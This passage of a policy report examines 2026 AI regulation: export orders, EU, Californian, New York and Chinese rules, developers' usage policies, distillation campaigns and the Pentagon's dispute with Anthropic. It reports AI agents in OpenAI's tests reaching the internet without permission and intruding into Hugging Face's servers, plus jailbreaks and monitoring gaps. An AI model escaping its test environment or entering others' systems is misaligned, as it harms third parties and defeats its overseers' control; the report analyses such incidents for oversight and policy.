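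Lutnick also reserved the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. If Anthropic broke a commitment, it could therefore lose its whole foreign market at once. The commitments are also vague. Anthropic cannot be sure what counts as detecting risks "proactively", and the official who decides this can also reimpose the order.

The best argument for the arrangement is its speed. In 18 days, without new legislation, the government obtained a repair, early access to future models and a channel for reporting attacks. A legislature would have taken far longer, although it would also have had to treat Anthropic's competitors the same way.

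To resolve the disagreement behind the order, Anthropic and its partners proposed a common way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic's tests would give Amazon's jailbreak a low score on the first criterion. Officials who believed it unlocked Mythos's full abilities would give it a high one, so the two sides would still need to agree on the evidence.

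### GPT-5.6: a limit without an order

OpenAI accepted a limit on its next model without receiving an export order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

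OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Quartz (2026) reports that the release started with 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the limit a short-term step that should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

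The request covered Americans as well as foreigners, which an export control could not have done directly. OpenAI did not need to check anyone's nationality, because it gave no one access at first and then added customers one at a time. The model was not yet on general sale, so the public did not lose a service it was already using.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI was free to refuse. It had been discussing the release with the administration since before the order to Anthropic. But by late June, OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that let a government deadline pass. One person familiar with the Anthropic case described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

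OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The earliest known action in the Hugging Face intrusion happened the same day. The intrusion came from OpenAI's own tests, so no limit on customers could have prevented it.

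## Writing and enforcing rules on how developers behave

A rule could have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion only by changing how OpenAI tested its models. Rules on developers' conduct can do that, but several current ones apply mainly once a developer offers a model to the public.

### What a conduct rule has to settle

The people writing a rule have to decide which developers must comply, what they must do before, at and after release, who checks that they comply, and what happens to a developer that breaks the rule. For example, a legislature worried about hacking could require developers to test each new model on an isolated network, publish the results at release, and report any attacks that customers later carry out with it.

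The hardest choice is whether to require a process or a result. A process rule might require a developer to write a safety plan and follow it. An inspector can check compliance by comparing the plan with the company's records, but a developer can comply by following a weak plan. A result rule might forbid the release of any model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Such a rule addresses the danger directly, but the developer and the regulator may disagree about which risks are unreasonable.

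The main binding rules differ most in whom they cover and how much a breach can cost:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Services open to the public in China, whatever their compute |
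| Before release | Test the model, reduce risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Much the same as California | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Set by other laws |
| Who enforces | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | Cyberspace Administration of China |
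| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Fines, suspension or blacklisting |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since 2023 |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model does serious harm across the European market. The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. That is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule and China's draft export catalogue. All four of the invented models used earlier to compare those two would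 exceed the European threshold, but only two exceed the higher one.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its tested capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools. This could cover a small distilled model that is very good at hacking, if the Commission finds out about it.

The main duties are in *Article 55*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must:

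- test the model by current methods, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders

Article 55 sets no pass marks or deadlines in days. A code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, adds some detail, such as a deadline of two to fifteen days for a first incident report, depending on the harm. Companies that have not signed must show the Commission that they comply by other means.

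The Commission can start by requesting documents. If those are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access through an API or to the source code. Under *Article 93*, it can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or supplies misleading information.

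Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory owe €15 million, though the act requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

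The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the official text shows no changes to the Commission's powers to evaluate, restrict or fine.

### California and New York

SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a large developer to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It counts the compute used in later rounds of training as well as the first.

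SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. Yet KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's servers. The likely reason is how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

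New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a result rule, which banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

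The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. If both laws had been in force and had covered the intrusion, New York's report would have been due on 22 July and California's on 3 August. But an OpenAI team had already noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A law that counted those escapes as incidents, and started the deadline when any employee learned of one, could have led to a report weeks before the intrusion.

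Illinois passed a similar bill in May 2026, SB 315, which also requires incident reports, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*

The federal government could still override these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute that does. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a single national standard for safety plans, audits and incident reports, according to the August opinion piece from Congressman Ted Lieu's office.

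### China

In China, a generative AI service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it opens to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025 and that products must display their filing numbers.

Of the four sets of rules, only this one makes a developer wait for a state review before release. The review mostly covers what the model says, so a model able to take over a company's network could still pass. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

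The rules exempt developers that do not offer their service to the public in China, so a laboratory there could run the kind of test that went wrong at OpenAI without filing anything.

### The voluntary American track

The US federal government has relied mainly on requests and promises. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary 30-day cybersecurity review of leading models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order explicitly did not establish any licensing of models.

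Federal agencies had until 1 August to write the framework for these reviews. A White House official said the agencies had finished on time, but they did not publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release it. The test questions may need to stay secret, but without knowing the standard, developers cannot prepare for a review and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competing companies alike.

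On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

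The accord had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
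| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December and meet its commitment before anyone had examined a model.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord still deals with the July incidents more directly than most binding rules do, because it applies during training and asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.

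### Who could stop a model

European and Chinese regulators can already take a model off the market. The European Commission can request this where it is "necessary and appropriate", and the provider can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. The nearest US equivalent so far is the June export control order. The commerce secretary imposed it without a published standard, and a company has little chance of overturning it in court.

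The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran, would require leading developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Lieu's opinion piece describes the trigger as an imminent or catastrophic-risk event, but it does not identify who would give the order or how a company could appeal. The bill needs to specify both, because a shutdown could cut off hospitals and banks that depend on the model. The ability to shut down a model also helps only if someone knows when to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time, but its security monitoring issued an alert only after the intrusion was over.

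Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act deals with that problem. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe releases, and the company later circulated a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

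Requiring a judge's approval would not necessarily make the power too slow, because courts can issue temporary orders within days. The requirement to show an imminent catastrophe is a bigger obstacle, since a judge would probably not have found one in the disputed jailbreak report behind the June order. Supporters of the draft could say that the law should work this way, while the officials who acted in June would probably object to waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

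Congress could instead give the power to a specialised body, such as the AI Safety Board proposed in another bill. A permanent board could employ people who know how to test models, and its past decisions would show developers what to expect. Unless Congress exempted the board, companies could also challenge the board's orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, which they cannot do with export controls.

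### Whether the rules reach a model still in testing

The Commission may soon have to decide how far the AI Act applies to a developer's own tests. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office had asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

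Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is the research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that a model used for research, development or prototyping does not count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act until it is on the market. Under a separate article, none of the act applies to research and testing before that point. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion seems to be exempt, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

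The Commission has several possible answers:

- **One of the models was on sale.** GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the release included the EU, the exemption for models not yet on the market would no longer have covered GPT-5.6.
- **The failure was in the risk assessment.** Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from development as well as from use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do this during internal research. But the duty applies to models that the act covers, so for the research model this argument leads back to the exemption.
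- **Internal use can count as marketing.** The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites a passage in the act's preamble about a provider that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The provider is treated as having marketed the model. Purely internal use can be an exception, but not for a model with systemic risk. This could cover a model that OpenAI's staff in Europe used for their daily work. It fits a hacking test in an American laboratory much less well.
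- **The test reached the real world.** The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. However, the act means a planned trial outside the laboratory, while OpenAI had planned an isolated one.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over GPT-5.6 and a weak one over the research model, which did most of the damage. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the intrusion, so OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission's case would be safer if it showed that a company's precautions were still inadequate after that date.

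A legislature that wants to cover testing can avoid most of these arguments by imposing duties on any developer that trains a model above a threshold, even if the developer never sells it. It could also define an incident by what the model did, such as entering another organisation's system without permission, so that the developer must report it even if nobody is injured. University researchers and small laboratories would remain exempt, because they rarely train models of that size.

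### Objections to conduct rules

**Developers report on themselves.** Under most of these rules, the developer runs the tests and decides whether something counts as an incident. Even the accord's outside auditors work for the companies they audit.

A company may also save money by staying silent. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost it €50 million in lost sales, and there is a one in five chance of the truth coming out anyway. If it does, the company loses the same sales and pays the maximum fine. California's maximum is $1 million, so silence costs about €10 million on average (0.2 × 51, treating dollars and euros as equal), which is less than the cost of disclosure. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the European maximum is €600 million, so silence costs €130 million on average (0.2 × 650), and disclosure is cheaper.

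Outside checks make violations more likely to be caught. The Commission can appoint its own experts, SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and victims sometimes notice intrusions themselves, as Hugging Face did. But Anthropic searched its own records and found intrusions that victims had missed. Requiring developers to keep such records and search them regularly may therefore be more useful than a higher fine.

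**Enforcement is slow.** The Hugging Face intrusion happened in July, the Commission sent formal questions by October, and it may not open an investigation until January. Fines and appeals would take longer still. By contrast, the June export control order had its effect within five hours.

Much of the delay comes from giving the company a hearing and access to a court, which Anthropic did not have before the June order. The Commission can also get results before it imposes a fine. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding. This resembles the agreement Anthropic reached with the Commerce Department in June, except that a published law gives the Commission this power. But the process still depends on the company's cooperation, and the AI Act has no real substitute for an emergency order.

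**The rules burden smaller firms more**, because testing, paperwork and lawyers cost them a larger share of their income. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that heavy-handed rules can protect the largest companies from competition, and cite Europe's shortage of leading technology firms as a warning. But they argue that China's filing system has not stopped its industry from moving quickly. The 700 completed filings support that to some extent, but they don't show how many companies gave up or never tried. The Chinese review also deals mostly with content, so it provides little evidence of what serious tests for hacking would cost.

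Compute thresholds exempt most small firms, though the European one may exempt fewer than it appears. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 6.9 million hours to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The same calculation gives $140 million for California's threshold, and California also has its revenue test. European legislators who wanted to protect start-ups could add a revenue test too, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

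**Developers may try to avoid rules by moving or by staying out of a market.** Moving a head office does little to escape the AI Act, because the Act applies to any provider that markets a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Staying out of the European market is a more effective way to avoid the Act, but European customers then lose access to the model, while a hacker elsewhere can still use it against them.

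The hardest developer to regulate is one that never sells its strongest model anywhere and uses it only for its own research. A rule triggered by sales imposes no duties on that company and even gives it a reason to delay release. Only a government with jurisdiction over the laboratory can regulate that internal use. For most leading American developers, that means California or the federal government.

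## Writing and enforcing usage policies and licence terms

A developer can limit how customers use its model without waiting for a legislature or an export official to act. Its terms also apply in every country where it sells.

A customer's contract usually includes several documents. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, require customers to follow its usage policy, its list of supported countries and its terms for particular products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who use its apps, businesses that use its API and the end users of products built on its models. An end user who deals only with one of those businesses may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic's practical remedy is to hold the business responsible.

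### What three developers forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies in late 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's revised policy to 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older and much shorter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
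| Cyber misuse | No finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's permission, no malicious software | No breaching other people's systems, no "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | No content that helps with phishing, malicious software or disruption of services |
| Weapons and military use | No designing or operating weapons, including targeting | No developing, buying or using weapons; national security work needs approval | No clause on weapons or military use, but a ban on facilitating violence |
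| Countries | Supported regions only, with a further test of who owns the customer | Supported countries only | Gemini API in available regions only |
| Training on the model's answers | Needs permission | Forbidden for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Forbidden for competing models |
| Exceptions | Verification programmes, tailored government contracts | Case by case, for approved partners | Education, science, art, or a substantial public benefit |

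Anthropic's rule on hacking allows users to look for flaws in a system only if they own it or have authority to test it. The rule does not help detect users who lie about having permission, as the attackers who posed as a security company in 2025 did.

None of the three policies excludes armed forces as customers. An army could use Claude for its payroll under the ordinary terms, but not to select targets. OpenAI requires approval for any national security purpose. This requirement probably covers some harmless office work, but it lets the company ask questions first.

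Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses on training differ more than they seem to. If a hospital used a model's summaries to train a small program that sorts referral letters, Anthropic's policy, read literally, would require the hospital to get Anthropic's permission. OpenAI's would not, because the program would not replace an OpenAI product. However, OpenAI's clause does cover using its model to grade, rank or correct a rival model's answers in training, even if the rival never copies any of the OpenAI model's text.

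### Barred countries, barred owners and identity checks

A ban on a country is easy to evade if it depends on where the customer is registered. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reports that Chinese firms were reaching the company's models through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic therefore extended its ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies.

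A Singapore start-up cannot be a customer if a Beijing company owns 60% of it, but it might be if the Beijing company owns 40% and does not control it in some other way. The announcement leaves open how to count indirect ownership. If the Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the start-up, multiplying the stakes gives 36%, but there is a majority owner at each step.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The ownership test tracks that risk only roughly. Read literally, it would exclude Volvo Cars, a Swedish manufacturer in which the Chinese group Geely holds a large majority, but admit a small Chinese-run company whose owners had put their shares in a relative's name abroad. It is also broader than BIS's suspended rule on subsidiaries, which concerns only owners on certain government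 lists.

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some advanced models through its API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a rival that wanted 200 verified accounts at once would need 200 people willing to lend their documents. These checks do not reliably establish nationality, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed.

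Resellers can undo both measures by hiding the real user. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, and OpenAI now requires its approval for any service that gives outsiders direct access to its models.

### Trusted access and Project Glasswing

Safeguards that apply to all customers have to be strict enough for a stranger with unknown motives, so they also hinder professionals. Under trusted access, a customer gives up anonymity and accepts more conditions in return for weaker safeguards. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for authorised security testers and a similar one for the life sciences. OpenAI introduced a comparable scheme for security work in February 2026.

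Project Glasswing is the most restricted version. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give defenders a head start over attackers, with partners including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, as well as more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, and later announced that it would extend the project to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries.

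Under Glasswing, Anthropic judges each organisation instead of each request. This avoids most of the trouble Hugging Face had when safeguards blocked its analysis of a real attack, but it makes Anthropic rely on its partners' security. If 200 organisations each gave 50 employees access, Anthropic would be trusting 10,000 people, most of whom it had never assessed. The group that gained access to Mythos in April did so without having to pass any vetting.

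The developer also decides whose systems become safer first. Starting with the largest software companies makes sense, because one repair to a common operating system protects millions of users, but a water company that runs old, specialised software benefits much less. Some of Glasswing's partners, such as Amazon and Google, are also Anthropic's investors and suppliers, so outsiders may reasonably ask how Anthropic chose them.

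### From a blocked request to a closed account

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then unlocks only low-risk work, and the user must still get through the rest of the margin to reach anything dangerous. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that this would frustrate users.

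A blocked request is weak evidence that a customer is malicious. Suppose that 100 requests in every million are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If each came from a different customer, a company that closed an account after every block would lose about 100 innocent customers for each attacker. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

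If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Google uses automated systems and human review, then notifies the user and may impose restrictions for repeated violations, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google's API terms, archived by ConductAtlas (2026), also let it stop a service while it investigates. Google and OpenAI both offer appeals.

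A developer needs records to investigate misuse. By default, OpenAI has kept API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms let it keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. Some business customers negotiate agreements under which the developer keeps no records. A classifier can still check their requests as they arrive, but investigators cannot later compare them with another account's. These agreements protect confidential information, such as a law firm's, but make misuse spread over a long period harder to find.

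Lawsuits are slow and require a defendant whom a court can reach. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted OpenAI service and had sold the access. Two months later it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Such people have never agreed to the developer's terms, so Microsoft relied partly on laws against computer intrusion. A developer that sued a foreign laboratory might also have to reveal how it caught the laboratory.

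### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages and replies with the model.

| Developer accused | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | What pointed to it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and data that led to particular researchers |
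| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers | Data attached to requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools | Similar data, and timing that fitted its product plans |

The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account need not look unusual. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic found the campaigns by noticing that many accounts behaved alike. It caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on, and when it released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

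The alleged campaigns varied widely in size. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, enough to train a model extensively in a few skills. DeepSeek would have collected 150 million, a small amount for that purpose. However, grades and carefully chosen reasoning examples can be more useful than their length suggests.

None of the three companies immediately answered reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had replied to a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025, in material published with a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It said its training data came from the web and included many pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but it had not deliberately added such answers. This explanation is plausible for part of the data, since people often post chatbot answers online. The reply does not address the separate accusation about Claude, which concerned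 DeepSeek's own accounts.

Google also reported in February 2026 that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its reasoning. Google did not publicly name a culprit. The US agencies' accusations in September made the developers' complaints a government position.

All of these figures count only misuse that someone noticed. Suppose a developer finds 1,000 malicious accounts in a year. It has missed about 111 if it catches 90% of all such accounts and 9,000 if it catches 10%, but its published report would look the same in either case. A rise to 2,000 the next year could mean that misuse had doubled or that the detectors had improved. The reports also leave out attackers who moved to an open-weight model after losing an account.

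Outsiders usually cannot check the attribution either, because the developer keeps the logs. Anthropic used its February report to argue for stricter export controls on chips, so it had a policy interest in the findings as well as a commercial one. A developer could produce better evidence by hiring testers to secretly misuse its service and publishing the share it caught, although this would only measure how well it detects methods the testers had thought of.

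### Licences for downloadable models

The developer of a downloadable model can put the same bans into a licence, but it sees nothing of what happens after the download.

Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, warfare and espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research institute, had used an early Llama model to build a tool called ChatBIT. They had adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions about intelligence and operations. Meta called any such use unauthorised.

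This came to light because the researchers named the model in a paper they published that June, not through any monitoring by Meta. A licence can be useful against people who are open about what they do, but a unit that wanted to hide its use of Llama would have left out the name.

Days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work, and in September 2025 it extended this permission to several allies in Europe and Asia. The ban on military use therefore now applies mainly to the foreign armies with the least reason to respect an American company's licence.

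Other developers have dropped such bans. DeepSeek's earlier model licence prohibited all military use, but since early 2025 it has released its main models under the MIT licence, which allows any use as long as copies include the copyright notice. OpenAI chose a similarly permissive licence for the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

Commercial terms work best in these licences. Llama's licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Very few companies are that large, Meta knows who they are, and their lawyers read licences. The Llama 4 licence also does not grant companies based in the European Union rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A large German manufacturer would probably comply, but a student in Munich could download a copy that someone else had posted.

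### Changing the terms

A developer can rewrite its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. OpenAI's public record lists 14 changes since February 2021, and the company announced the most recent change 30 days before it took effect. This speed is useful when a model gains a new ability. Anthropic added a section on attacks against computers and networks in September 2025, after its models had begun carrying out long tasks on their own, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025).

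The same freedom lets a developer remove a limit. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, a change that another outlet noticed before The Washington Times (2024) reported it. OpenAI said that it still forbade developing weapons and that some national security work fitted its mission. In its public record, OpenAI says that month's revision made the policy clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention the military. In February 2025, Google withdrew a separate pledge not to build AI for weapons, and customers and the public had no vote on either company's decision.

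Commercial motives can also shape the terms. OpenAI justifies its training clause as a safety measure, because a copy can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. Yet the clause forbids training only competing models, however careful their developers are, so a careless customer may still train a model that does not compete. A rule written only for safety would depend on the new model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI might reply that it cannot inspect every customer's model, and that competing models are the most likely to be dangerous.

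Some limits cost the developer money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also listed competition from those firms among its reasons, so the rule probably served both security and Anthropic's market position.

### The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's terms

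Most customers accept the terms as they are, but a government can negotiate. Anthropic has long adapted its policy for some agencies. In a 2025 version of its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, Anthropic said it considered an agency's legal powers, the safeguards in place and the agency's willingness to keep talking to the company. It relaxed several rules for the Pentagon but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

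In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Amodei three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. In early March, the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove it within 180 days.

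The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might enforce its policy in the middle of an operation. Officials cited the company's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards, and an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the latter was a misunderstanding and said that it had no remote "kill switch".

The two court rulings on the dispute concerned separate designations under different laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the first designation on 27 August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim" and noted that officials had also forbidden defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

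The other designation rests on a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. It accepted that an installed copy might be safe from interference, but noted that the Pentagon would need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes through training.

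A developer enforces a ban in its usage policy by training the model to refuse or by withdrawing the service, and the court treated the power to do this as the risk. Under that reasoning, the better a developer can enforce its terms, the easier it is for the Pentagon to exclude it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the act was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

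The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On the other side, a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product is unreliable. The Pentagon was also free to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the government had to act quickly and could not trust a supplier that might add new limits.

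OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's principles for national security work cover the same two subjects in looser terms. They exclude mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but they do not require a person to approve every action, and they allow OpenAI to support systems that help select targets. How much the limit on force restricts the military depends largely on who interprets "appropriate" during a war, when the developer may not be able to see how its model is being used.

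The dispute may also have influenced the June export order. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Both points are some evidence of this, although the reported jailbreak gave the Commerce Department a separate reason to act.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the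 Pentagon can meanwhile keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

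## Working out whom each instrument binds across borders

A developer's usage policy binds a customer in Seoul because the customer accepted it. A foreign government needs another legal basis to bind someone there. American export controls apply based on the item, the person or the company's owner, while the EU's AI Act applies based on the market where a developer offers its model.

### Controls that follow the item

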